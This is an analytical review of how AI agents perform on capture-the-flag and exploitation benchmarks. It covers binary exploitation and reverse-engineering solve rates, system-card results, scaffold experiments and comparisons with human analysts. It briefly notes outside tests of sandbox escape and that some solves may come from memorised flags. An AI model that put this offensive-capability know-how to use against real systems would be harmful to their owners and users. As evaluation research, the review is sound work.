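| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 13 of 13 | 16 of 18 |

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 are identical in all four categories to those for Sonnet 4.6 in its *System Card* (2026). The share of reverse engineering (rev) challenges solved rose from half to all in less than a year. Binary exploitation (pwn) has the lowest solve rate in the later results.

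The pwn result may not be an improvement. From the Opus 4.5 card onward, Anthropic's charts have smaller totals than its text, with two fewer challenges in pwn. If Anthropic dropped two of the original nine and Opus 4 had solved neither of them, Opus 4 would have solved 5 of the remaining 7, the same as Opus 4.6. Dropped challenges could not fully explain the gains in the other categories. In rev, for instance, Opus 4 could have solved at most 4 of the remaining 6, and Opus 4.6 solved all 6. The 2024 results on NYU CTF Bench were similar, in that a stronger model solved twice as many rev challenges but the same number of pwn challenges.

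The difference between the pwn and rev solve rates in the last published results could easily be chance, because there were so few challenges. Solving 5 of 7 is compatible with a true solve rate anywhere from 29% to 96%, and solving 6 of 6 is compatible with any rate above 54%.

### Uncertain totals and public tasks

Anthropic doesn't explain why the totals in its text and charts differ. The text of the later cards may be out of date, because much of it repeats the Opus 4 card word for word. The Opus 4.5 card even repeats the announcement that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time.

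Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, a post about the tests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, adds another discrepancy. It reports that Opus 4 solved 31 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25, which matches the sum of Anthropic's categories. But it gives the total number of challenges as 48, while Anthropic's categories, including network attacks, add up to 58. Opus 4's overall solve rate is 65% with Irregular's total and 53% with Anthropic's. Irregular may have been counting a reduced set, since the four smaller totals in Anthropic's later charts and the four network challenges in Anthropic's text add up to 48. However, Irregular's figure of 80% for web challenges fits the original total of 15 web challenges.

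A more serious problem is that, as Anthropic notes, the category results include the model's performance on Cybench, whose tasks and solutions are public. Anthropic doesn't specify how many Cybench tasks it counted in each category, and Irregular describes the challenges as its own suite, so the overlap may be partial. If Anthropic included every pwn and rev task from Cybench, those tasks would account for 2 of the 9 pwn challenges and 6 of the 8 rev challenges.

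Opus 4.6's perfect rev score could come entirely from Cybench, which also has six rev tasks. This is unlikely given Anthropic's description of the category, since the typical Cybench rev task requires understanding a program but not exploiting it. Still, nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the improvement in rev came from new challenges rather than from tasks whose solutions were online.

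Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task it attempted in at least one of 30 tries, so the two pwn challenges it never solved must have been private. Anthropic hasn't published the stage at which those runs ended.

### Cybench scores since 2025

Cybench allows comparisons over a longer period, but Anthropic has changed both the set of tasks and the metric it reports. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 tasks (56%), apparently with up to 30 attempts per task. From Sonnet 4.5 onward, Anthropic reports a stricter measure, the average success rate of a single attempt (pass@1). The table shows each model's pass@1 scores from successive cards.

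| Model | Opus 4.5 card, 39 tasks | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards, 37 tasks | Mythos Preview card, 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Not listed |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Mythos Preview | – | – | 1.00 |

Opus 4.5 has three different scores. Anthropic gives no reason for the change from 0.82 to 0.79, although it left out one of the 40 tasks for the first score and three for the second. For the last column, Anthropic explains that its grading software had marked correct flags as wrong. It also left out two more tasks, so the increases don't come from corrected grading alone. Such errors would be easy to mistake for a lack of skill, and a difference of a few percentage points between models on Cybench could come from the grader.

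Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 in its own system card, where it solved each of the 37 tasks at least once in 30 attempts but failed some individual attempts. In the corrected results, it succeeded on every attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, succeeded on all 10 attempts at each task.

In 2024, none of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested solved any of Cybench's six harder pwn and rev tasks. Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task except three that it didn't attempt, so no breakdown by category is needed to show that it solved some of these six. Even if all three unattempted tasks were among them, it solved the other three, including at least two of the five that seem to come without source code. Recent models can therefore solve tasks involving compiled programs at Cybench's level of difficulty.

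Some of this success may come from memorization. Cybench came out in 2024, and Sonnet 4.6's training data includes public web pages up to May 2025. Anthropic warns that training data may include answers to tests that are available online.

### The end of the category breakdown

Sonnet 4.6 was the last model for which Anthropic published results by category. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported only Cybench from its CTF tests, explaining that the model's scores on nearly all of them were too close to the maximum to show further progress. It also considered attacks on real software more informative than what it called "gamified benchmarks".

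The decision leaves a gap in the evidence on pwn because Anthropic hasn't reported whether Mythos Preview solved the two pwn challenges that Opus 4.6 never solved. The word "nearly" could allow for those two. Opus 4.6 also failed many of the hardest tasks in Anthropic's other security tests, so the CTF suites had become too easy while there were still security tasks the model couldn't do.

By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced CTFs with tests of exploitation in widely used software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers four such tests, all on open-source software, along with a benchmark of multi-stage network attacks. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known vulnerabilities, the agent gets the source code, the build settings and an input that already triggers the flaw, so much of the early work is done before it starts. These tests measure exploitation well, but they can't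 replace the reverse-engineering CTF suite as a measure of binary-only work.

ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress against 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent gets a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes the flaw. In another test, which Anthropic calls OSS-Fuzz, the agent has to find an unknown flaw in one of about 830 targets from open-source projects and exploit it as far as it can. In the Firefox test, the agent starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 found in version 147 of the browser and has to turn one of them into a working attack. This test leaves out the browser's outer layer of protection.

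| Model | ExploitBench: complete exploits | OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | Firefox: runs with at least partial control | Firefox: runs with a complete exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 38.5% | 0 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 99 | 79.4% | 4 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 132 | 80% | 13 | 90.0% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are nearly equal at finding crashes on OSS-Fuzz, but Mythos 5 produced three times as many complete exploits. In Firefox, they also performed similarly on partial control but differed widely on complete attacks. Skill at reading source or compiled code can't explain most of the difference, because both models had the same material and did about equally well in the early stages. They differed mainly in the later stages, where source code should help least.

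An odd result in the Mythos Preview card points to the same stages. Almost every successful Firefox run relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them from the test, Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better than before. From a few transcripts, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.6 had probably recognised the two flaws as the most promising but couldn't turn them into primitives. Without them, it explored other flaws and had more success.

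Stopping early was only a minor reason for Opus 5's incomplete attacks on ExploitBench. In one version of the benchmark, the scaffold prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a complete exploit. This raised its average score from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 points.

### Irregular's account of failed runs

Irregular's post on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes how the models behaved, which solve rates don't show. Its detailed examples involve websites and Windows networks, although the suite also includes binary exploitation and reverse engineering. The examples are still useful for comparison because they include failures where the agent had readable source code.

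One target was a website that identified its users by a number from 0 to 999, so an attacker could try them all. The agent could read the site's source code, but this gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model, little help because it couldn't connect what it read in different files. It tended to focus too much on the last file it had opened and to try unrelated standard attacks, and it almost never succeeded. Sonnet 4 sometimes found the weakness by working through a list of common flaws, whereas Opus 4 found it by analysing the code.

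In another web challenge, the agent had to exploit a flaw that exposed files on the server, then extract the flag from a PDF. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. Sonnet 4 usually identified the flaw but rarely completed the attack, while Opus 4 completed it in well over half of its attempts. This task required no reverse engineering, but it showed the same gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it as the Firefox results.

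Irregular also found that both Claude 4 models often chose a suitable tool and then misread its output or set it up incorrectly. When one of Sonnet 4's scripts failed because a folder didn't exist, the model created the folder but abandoned the script and tried something else. Mistakes like these would probably do more damage in pwn, where an attack may involve a long chain of dependent steps, so a low pwn score could reflect poor planning even if the model understood the program well.

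The instructions also mattered, but more for some models than for others. Irregular told the models to run several commands at once to save turns. Opus 4 did so and learned more about its target early on, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ran only two or three simple commands. An improvement to the scaffold can therefore widen the gap between models.

Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* sorts challenges into three broad types, one of which combines reverse engineering, code analysis, cryptography and exploitation. A solve rate for that type would mix source-level and binary-only tasks, so it couldn't show whether the model did worse on the binary ones.

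### Government testers

Government institutes have tested several Claude models before release, but the results published in Anthropic's system cards concern whole networks more than individual programs. The UK AI Security Institute gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed "The Last Ones", a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. On "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model the institute had tested by July 2026. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview had completed that network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

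The institute builds these networks around weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An agent may be able to get through them without exploiting an unfamiliar compiled program, so success is weak evidence of skill at binary exploitation. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that misses an early step never reaches the later ones. The institute expects a larger token budget to improve the results, so they are a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic's CTF results use the best of 30 attempts, so they are closer to an upper bound on what the model does reliably.

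More direct evidence exists but is unpublished. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.6 on hundreds of cyber challenges over a week, using tens of millions of tokens. Anthropic mentions the exercise but gives no solve rate or categories. Outside testers also tested Mythos Preview on CTF challenges, but the findings in its card cover only networks and attempts to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Either set of results might settle whether the newest models still do worse at pwn, if the testers recorded which challenges came with source code.

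Anthropic lets all users ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks requests to find them in compiled programs, because it considers that work more common among attackers. It turned such safeguards off for its own tests, and security professionals can apply for an exemption. An independent researcher with ordinary access could therefore measure a large gap between the same bugs with and without source code, even if the model were equally good at finding both. To avoid this, the researcher would need an exemption, or would at least need to count blocked requests separately from failed attempts.

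## Experiments that change the agent's tools and instructions

A better scaffold can nearly double the number of CTF challenges that the same model solves. Published experiments mostly don't show larger gains in pwn and rev than in other categories, though we would expect them if poor tools were the main reason for low scores on compiled programs. On easy challenges, the gains are large but come mainly from basic repairs. On harder ones, the gains are spread across the categories, and so few pwn tasks were solved that luck could explain much of the change in pwn scores.

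### From 29% to 95% on InterCode-CTF

In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81 tasks (29%) from InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school challenges. In September, the creators of the EnIGMA agent reported solving 72 of 100. By December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research had solved 81 of 85 (95%) with a much simpler design, described in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

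Palisade's plain agent works from an ordinary command line. On each turn it writes a thought, issues a command and reads the output. It has 30 turns, makes a plan before the twelfth, and gets five attempts at each task. Turtayev and colleagues installed the programs that models had tried to use in earlier runs, but banned text editors and other interactive programs. EnIGMA, by contrast, was promoted mainly for its interactive tools.

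The models and task sets behind these three scores differed, as well as the scaffolds. DeepMind tested Gemini, while Palisade's agent used GPT-4o for most of its work and o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, for the plan. Palisade also removed 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on online resources that were no longer available. If all 72 of EnIGMA's solves were among the 85 remaining tasks, its solve rate on them was 85%, and Palisade's gain over EnIGMA may be as small as 10 percentage points.

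Turtayev and colleagues also ran tests that come closer to isolating the scaffold. In InterCode's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten. In the plain agent, GPT-4o also wrote the plan and solved 79 with five attempts. The new scaffold therefore added at least 36 solved tasks, despite fewer attempts. Using o1-preview for the plan added only two more.

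Most of the useful changes were unrelated to compiled programs. The original scaffold stopped after 10 turns, showed the model only its last five exchanges and cut each command's output to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished agent, which solved 81 tasks. The number solved fell most, to 73, when they removed the feature that forces the model to write its commands and answers in a valid format. It fell by four when they limited the agent to 10 turns, and by three when they removed either the plan or the extra software, differences small enough to be chance.

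| Category | GPT-4 in the original scaffold | Plain agent, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 | 29 of 29 |
| Rev | 7 of 27 | 25 of 26 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 14 of 15 |
| Forensics | 7 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Pwn | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Web | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Turtayev and colleagues describe binary exploitation as saturated, but the 100% score in that category comes from a single task, because they removed the other three. The rise in reverse engineering, from 26% to 96%, is much better supported and is nearly the same as the rise in cryptography, from 21% to 93%.

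Even the rev result may reveal little about how well agents handle compiled code. Turtayev and colleagues list no decompiler or debugger among their extra packages. InterCode's tasks come from picoCTF, a contest that Ji and colleagues entered with their own agent in 2024. That agent did better than human players of similar overall skill in rev and cryptography, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the challenges in both categories mainly requiring an understanding of source code. It was about level with those players in pwn and behind them in web.

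Some of the 81 solves may come from memorized flags. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of these were probably easy enough to solve at a glance. But GPT-4o would have had the same flags memorized in the old scaffold, so memorization can't explain much of its improvement.

An experiment on memory flaws with readable source code gives stronger evidence that scaffolds held exploitation scores down. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests whether a model can exploit flaws in snippets of code. Turtayev and colleagues recount that Google's Project Zero changed the agent design in 2024 and raised the score from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on more advanced memory corruption. The model scored poorly at first even though it could read the source, so a low score on a similar compiled target wouldn't by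 itself show that reverse engineering was the problem.

### Interactive tools and divided work on NYU CTF Bench

The harder NYU benchmark has enough pwn and rev tasks for a more useful comparison. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares three scaffolds that use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The baseline, a simple agent that Shao and colleagues released with the benchmark, has a command line and a decompiler. EnIGMA adds a debugger and a connection to the challenge server that stays open between commands. It also gives the model worked examples and uses a second model to summarise long outputs.

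D-CIPHER instead divides the work among several copies of the model. A planner decides what to do and hands out one job at a time. For each job, a new executor starts with an empty history and returns a short summary when it finishes. Only executors can call the decompiler, so thousands of lines of decompiled code never enter the planner's history. Before the planner starts, a third agent, the auto-prompter, explores the challenge for up to five rounds and writes the planner's opening instructions. D-CIPHER has no interactive tools, and each run has a budget of $3.

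The table converts the published percentages into numbers of solved challenges. The last two columns show D-CIPHER with one of its parts removed.

| Category | Challenges | Baseline | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | No auto-prompter | No planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn | 39 | 3 (7.7%) | 7 (18.0%) | 5 (12.8%) | 11 (28.2%) | 3 (7.7%) |
| Rev | 51 | 11 (21.6%) | 9 (17.7%) | 15 (29.4%) | 14 (27.5%) | 13 (25.5%) |
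| Cryptography | 52 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Web | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Forensics | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| All | 200 | 26 (13.0%) | 27 (13.5%) | 38 (19.0%) | 44 (22.0%) | 28 (14.0%) |

EnIGMA solved four more pwn challenges than the baseline, but two fewer rev challenges and one fewer across the other categories. This is roughly what one would expect if a debugger and a live connection help an agent build an attack more than they help it read a program. But the effect nearly disappears with other models. EnIGMA raised GPT-4o's pwn solves from 2 to 3 and left GPT-4 Turbo's at 2.

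Even the results on Claude aren't fully comparable. Udeshi and colleagues ran the baseline on recent versions of each model but took EnIGMA's results from its published records, which probably used an older release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the table understates how much EnIGMA's tools contributed.

D-CIPHER improved most over the baseline in rev and cryptography, solving four more challenges in each. Udeshi and colleagues attribute this to the division of labour, since both categories produce long outputs that take several steps to analyse. In "gibberish_check", a rev challenge about a password checker, successive executors studied the program's code and behaviour, and the last one wrote a working solution. EnIGMA identified some of the same features but started guessing flags. Dividing the work caused problems on "collision_course", a cryptography challenge that D-CIPHER failed with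 GPT-4o. Each new executor had to re-examine the previous one's files, and errors built up. EnIGMA solved the challenge by improving a single script over several tries.

Without its planner, D-CIPHER lost 4 of its 20 pwn and rev solves and 6 of its 18 solves in other categories, which suggests that the planner is not especially useful for compiled programs. Replacing the executors' model with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku reduced total solves by 12, compared with 10 for removing the planner.

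Udeshi and colleagues tested three models in every scaffold. With the baseline, these models together solved 28 of 270 pwn and rev challenges and 22 of 330 others. EnIGMA added 5 solves in each group, and D-CIPHER added 8 in pwn and rev and 14 in the rest. On this evidence, neither scaffold helped more with the binary categories than with the others.

According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, better scaffolds help most in web challenges. The NYU results are compatible with this, since the three models' web solves rose from 1 of 57 with the baseline to 4 with D-CIPHER. But three extra solves are too few to show which category benefits most.

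Some failed runs involved tool problems specific to compiled programs. On one pwn challenge, GPT-4o tried to control a debugger with a script but never got past errors caused by missing supporting software. Gemini 1.5 Flash started an interactive reverse-engineering program but then entered that program's commands in the ordinary command line, where they didn't work. The spending limit wasn't a particular obstacle in pwn. With Claude, D-CIPHER reached the limit on 19 of 39 pwn challenges (49%), compared with 27 of 51 in rev (53%) and 33 of 52 in cryptography (63%).

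### When the prompt-writing agent was removed

In the table, pwn solves rose from 5 to 11 when Udeshi and colleagues removed the auto-prompter and gave the planner fixed instructions. Rev solves fell by one, web solves rose by one, and the other categories didn't change.

Udeshi and colleagues examine five pwn challenges that D-CIPHER solved only without the auto-prompter. They attribute the failures to the auto-prompter's poor exploration of compiled programs and its incomplete summaries. In "slithery", the Python sandbox, the auto-prompter was misled by a piece of encoded text and directed the planner to the wrong variables. In "unlimited_subway" and "got_milk", it found almost no useful information about the program.

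The other two cases fit the explanation less well. For "bigboy", the auto-prompter correctly identified the flaw and described how to exploit it, but the planner still failed. For "baby_boi", the auto-prompter listed every necessary step but without enough detail. The cases where exploration failed are also hard to explain this way, because when the auto-prompter produces no instructions, D-CIPHER falls back on the fixed ones it uses in the version without an auto-prompter. Any such run would have started with the same instructions and a slightly smaller budget.

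This gap could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and had attempted separate samples of 39 tasks, a difference at least as large as 5 against 11 would occur about one time in six. They attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise, but the result then depends on how many challenges both versions solved. If the version without the auto-prompter solved the same five challenges as the full system plus six more, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the full system solved exactly one challenge that the other version missed, the figure would be 7%.

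These odds still make the result look stronger than it is. Udeshi and colleagues removed two parts of D-CIPHER, one at a time, with each of two models and reported results in six categories each time. The rise in pwn stands out partly because it is the largest of the 24 differences. With GPT-4o, removing the auto-prompter lowered pwn solves from 3 to 2 and raised rev solves from 7 to 9. On Cybench, Claude solved one fewer task without the auto-prompter.

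Another experiment by Udeshi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. They lowered GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 1.0 to 0.95. D-CIPHER's total fell from 21 solves to 18, with one fewer in each of pwn, rev and cryptography. Such a small change should barely affect the model's behaviour, so most of the drop is probably noise, although they conclude that higher temperatures help with creative problem-solving. The auto-prompter may well have spoiled some pwn runs, but repeated runs would be needed to show that it caused most of the gap.

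Whatever the cause, the 11 solves show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than the baseline suggested. It solved unlimited_subway, which requires extracting a stack canary, and baby_boi, which requires an address leak followed by several more steps. The model could complete these attacks, but not reliably.

*CRAKEN* (2025), which describes another agent for the same benchmark, lists the challenges that different scaffolds solved. EnIGMA and the full version of D-CIPHER solved four of the same pwn challenges, including puffin. EnIGMA also solved three that D-CIPHER missed, and D-CIPHER solved one other. With the five case-study challenges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved at least 13 of 39 (33%) in at least one scaffold, compared with 3 for the baseline. Some of that difference comes from having three chances instead of one, and slithery doesn't involve a compiled program.

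### Four scaffolds on Cybench

Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds, including the interactive terminal that helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hindered GPT-4o. Their standard agent, structured bash, has to reflect on the last output, update its plan and explain its thinking before each command. One variation removes everything but the command, and another adds web search. The 
last, the interactive terminal, replaces separate commands with a pseudoterminal, a continuous session in which the agent can keep a program open and type into it, as pwn challenges often require. Agents had three attempts at each task.

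| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of 40 | GPT-4o, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 (17.5%) | 7 (17.5%) |
| Commands only | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Pseudoterminal | 8 (20.0%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Web search | 8 (20.0%) | 6 (15.0%) |

The differences are small, but an error recorded in the logs could explain GPT-4o's decline. In a continuous session, a command runs only if the agent ends it with a line break, the equivalent of pressing Enter. In one run, GPT-4o left out the line break, received no output and concluded that something was wrong with the terminal. It needed eight more tries to add the line break, and then left it out again.

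The commands-only version failed for a different reason. The flag in "It Has Begun" is split into two pieces. With structured bash, GPT-4o decoded one piece, noted that it was incomplete and looked for the rest. In the commands-only runs, it submitted an incomplete flag as soon as it had one.

The pseudoterminal helped Claude more when Zhang and colleagues also provided guiding questions, raising its solves from 7 to 11. The hardest of these was Unbreakable, the Python sandbox. But neither model solved any of the six harder pwn and rev tasks, so an interactive session wasn't enough for these models to solve the harder compiled targets.

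### Elaborate scaffolds and newer models

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* keeps D-CIPHER fixed and changes the model instead. Its benchmark, CTFTiny, has 50 NYU challenges, chosen partly by how often earlier agents had solved them; 11 are pwn and 16 are rev. With one attempt per challenge, the number solved ranged from 4 for Llama 4 Maverick to 38 for Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the scaffold never produced nearly as wide a range on the NYU benchmark.

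Claude Sonnet 4 solved 7 of the 11 pwn challenges and 13 of the 16 rev challenges, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 8 in pwn and 11 in rev. Across all seven models, the solve rates were 36% for pwn, 39% for rev and 44% for the remaining categories combined. Because the selection of challenges depended on earlier agents' success, these rates don't measure how hard the categories are in general, but there is little sign in them that the models are especially weak at the binary categories.

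Ordinary settings had large effects even when the scaffold and model stayed the same. GPT-4.1 solved 20 challenges with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, but only 10 with a limit of 8,192. A low score may therefore come from a setting unrelated to cybersecurity.

More recent open-weight models still benefit somewhat from elaborate scaffolds. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several scaffolds on NYU CTF Bench, starting with a deliberately minimal agent. Their own system diagnoses each failed run and rewrites the agent's strategy, command-line rules, output handling and notes on attack techniques. It does this separately for each challenge, with up to 16 runs in total.

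| Model | Minimal agent, 4 attempts | NYU baseline, 4 attempts | D-CIPHER, 4 attempts | Minimal agent, 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 38.6% | 35.4% | 42.2% | 39.6% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.0% | 22.9% | 27.6% | 22.4% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19.4% | 18.2% | 26.6% | 20.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 29.2% |

The NYU baseline, with its built-in decompiler, was no better overall than the minimal agent. D-CIPHER added 1 to 7 percentage points. Revising the scaffold after each failure helped considerably more, scoring 9 to 15 points higher than 16 attempts with an unchanged agent. Since extra attempts alone had almost stopped helping, these models evidently had abilities that the minimal agent didn't bring out. The figures combine all six categories, so they don't show how much of the gain was in pwn or rev.

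On AutoPenBench, a set of simulated attacks on computer systems, specialist agents often did worse than the minimal agent. Kimi-K2.5 solved 60% of the tasks in four attempts with the minimal agent, but only 42% and 39% with two agents designed for the benchmark.

General-purpose coding agents are now strong baselines. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa et al., 2026) tested several custom designs on 30 web challenges, and Anthropic's Claude Code did about as well as those designs, solving 19. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026) ran five scaffolds with the same model on 33 Cybench tasks, none of which the paper classes as pwn. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each solved 15. CAI, a specialist security framework from the same group, solved 7, but it also had a stricter spending limit.

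One rev task in that experiment went against the overall ranking. On Crushing, the message-scrambling program, Claude Code and Codex both failed to find the flag in their 30 minutes. GCAI, a scaffold of only 1,344 lines, solved it in 90 seconds with the same model. GCAI also solved RPGO in about 24 seconds, while the first human team to solve it needed 45 minutes. However, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues developed GCAI by having a model repeatedly rewrite its code and keeping the versions that scored higher on Cybench tasks. These quick solves may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark more than an advantage of simple scaffolds on compiled programs.

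Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model because a frontier model would solve so many of the easier tasks that scaffolds would differ less in their results. Claude Opus 4.6 has already solved nearly all of Cybench with standard tools. An elaborate scaffold could still make such a model cheaper to run or more consistent, but measuring its effect on pwn performance would require harder challenges than Cybench's.

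## Tests of reverse engineering alone

Rev challenges usually require no address leak or attack on a live server, so failing one is much stronger evidence of trouble reading machine code than failing a pwn challenge. In tests published in 2026, agents solved most contest-sized rev challenges, and a decompiler made hardly any difference. Most models did much worse on programs thousands of lines long, and worse still when the builder had protected the program against analysis. The strongest models have since solved most of those too.

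### Contest challenges with and without a decompiler

Nishizaka and colleagues selected 24 of the reverse engineering challenges from 15 international contests held in 2025. All are Linux programs that check an input, and an agent can solve them offline. Each agent had up to three attempts and stopped at its first success. The agents had internet access, but the researchers excluded any run in which an agent had opened a published solution.

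The researchers tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro through its website. They ran Claude Code and Codex on all 24 challenges twice, once with a decompiler installed and once without. ChatGPT has only one result because they couldn't control the tools in its sandbox.

| Agent | With a decompiler | Without a decompiler |
|---|---|---|
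| Claude Code | 15 of 24 (63%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Codex | 14 of 24 (58%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | 19 of 24 (79%), tools not controlled | – |

At least one agent solved 21 of the 24 challenges (88%). For Claude Code and Codex, results with and without the decompiler differed in only 4 of 48 pairs, and in three of those the agent succeeded only without it. If the agents had depended on C-like output, they should have lost many solves without the decompiler. With so few attempts, chance could explain all four differences.

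The logs show that the decompiler mattered so little because the agents worked out the central check from the machine instructions. They probably did so because obfuscated programs often depend on details of registers and memory that decompiled code hides. The agents used a disassembler on every challenge and sometimes never opened the decompiler. When they did, they mostly used it to get an overview or to find functions and pieces of text. Eight of the challenges contain a custom virtual machine, an interpreter for an instruction set that the challenge's author invented and that no general-purpose decompiler can translate. The agents solved six of these eight by writing their own emulator or disassembler.

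The decompiler seems to have hurt agents' performance on two challenges. In one, the program does its calculations through C++ error handling, which the decompiled code obscured. Claude Code failed with the decompiler but succeeded in 36 minutes without it. In the other, "Jormugandr", the decompiled code made it look as if the program called a particular function to check the input. That function is a decoy that never runs, and several agents derived a wrong solution from it.

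A decompiler can still save time. On the 15 challenges that Claude Code solved both with and without one, it took a total of 225 minutes with the decompiler and 339 without it. Codex took about as long either way. In earlier work, Ji and colleagues had to tell their agent to look at the decompiled version. For these newer agents, a missing decompiler no longer convincingly explains a low rev score.

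None of this shows how much the original source code would have helped. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Humans vs. Machines* (2026). They gave nine models two small programs, a server with a custom protocol and an encrypted file manager. The models could use IDA Pro but not a debugger. Each model wrote up what it found, and an automated grader checked the write-up for seven points of understanding. In some runs, the tools returned the original source instead of decompiled code.

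Doria and colleagues found that open-weight models did considerably better at understanding a program when given a more readable version of it, but they detected no significant change for frontier models. They also found that giving a model the whole decompiled program at once helped more than having it retrieve source code through the tools, so part of the difficulty was finding the right code.

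This experiment is close to ideal because it tests the same program in two forms. For frontier models, it is evidence that missing source code is not the main obstacle. But it covers only two small programs, with five runs per version. The best frontier models had also already reached the level of skilled human analysts, so source code could not have helped them much.

### How agents compare with people

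Challenges that few human teams solved were mostly hard for the agents too. Nishizaka and colleagues measured difficulty for humans by each contest's solve rate, the share of teams that solved a challenge among those that solved at least one. The agents did unexpectedly well when a program contained a familiar logic puzzle. Only 2.1% of teams solved "pipe-dream", which hides a pipe-laying puzzle behind messages between processes, but every agent solved it. Every agent also solved a Nurikabe puzzle (solved by 6.5% of teams) and a Kakuro (7.1%). An agent that has seen many such puzzles may recognise one from its rules, while a human may see only odd arithmetic on bits.

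Human teams did better on "1Zwasm", which no agent solved. The challenge includes an open-source program that runs WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code. The challenge's author modified the program by shuffling the numbers that stand for each instruction. People could find the relevant part by consulting the original project's source code. The agents tried to work out the new numbering from the binary alone and kept reverting to the standard one.

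Contest solve rates are an imperfect human baseline because many contests allow players to use AI. For *CREBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead recruited three specialists and barred them from using language models. The benchmark covers one kind of program, a checker that encrypts its input and compares the result with a stored value. They combined 48 standard ciphers with three insecure ways of storing the key and three levels of difficulty to make 432 challenges. An agent gets the binary and decompiled code. It earns 25 points each for naming the cipher, extracting the key, rewriting the program's encryption in Python and finding the input the program accepts, which serves as the flag.

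GPT-5.4, the best of eight models, averaged 64 points and recovered the flag in 59% of challenges, with three attempts at each. The specialists worked only on 48 challenges from the hardest level, with one attempt and a two-hour limit. They averaged 92 points and recovered 90% of the flags. On the same 48 challenges, GPT-5.4 recovered 40% of the flags and averaged 48 points, about 45 fewer than the specialists. Chen and colleagues report a gap of 28 points because they compare the specialists' average with GPT-5.4's average on all challenges.

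Doria and colleagues reported much better results for agents in October 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point (out of seven) of the top human analysts on both programs. The models were newer, but the task was also different. An agent could score well by explaining the program, whereas CREBench also requires working code and an exact answer.

### How failed runs go wrong

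Nishizaka and colleagues identified four weaknesses from the failed runs. One is *plan persistence*, where an agent keeps following an approach that isn't working. For example, agents tried symbolic execution on one program because its control flow was tangled. This technique treats the input as an unknown and solves for the values that lead to success. The number of possible paths exploded, but agents in some runs kept using it. Another weakness is *context limitation*, where an agent loses track of earlier evidence during a long run.

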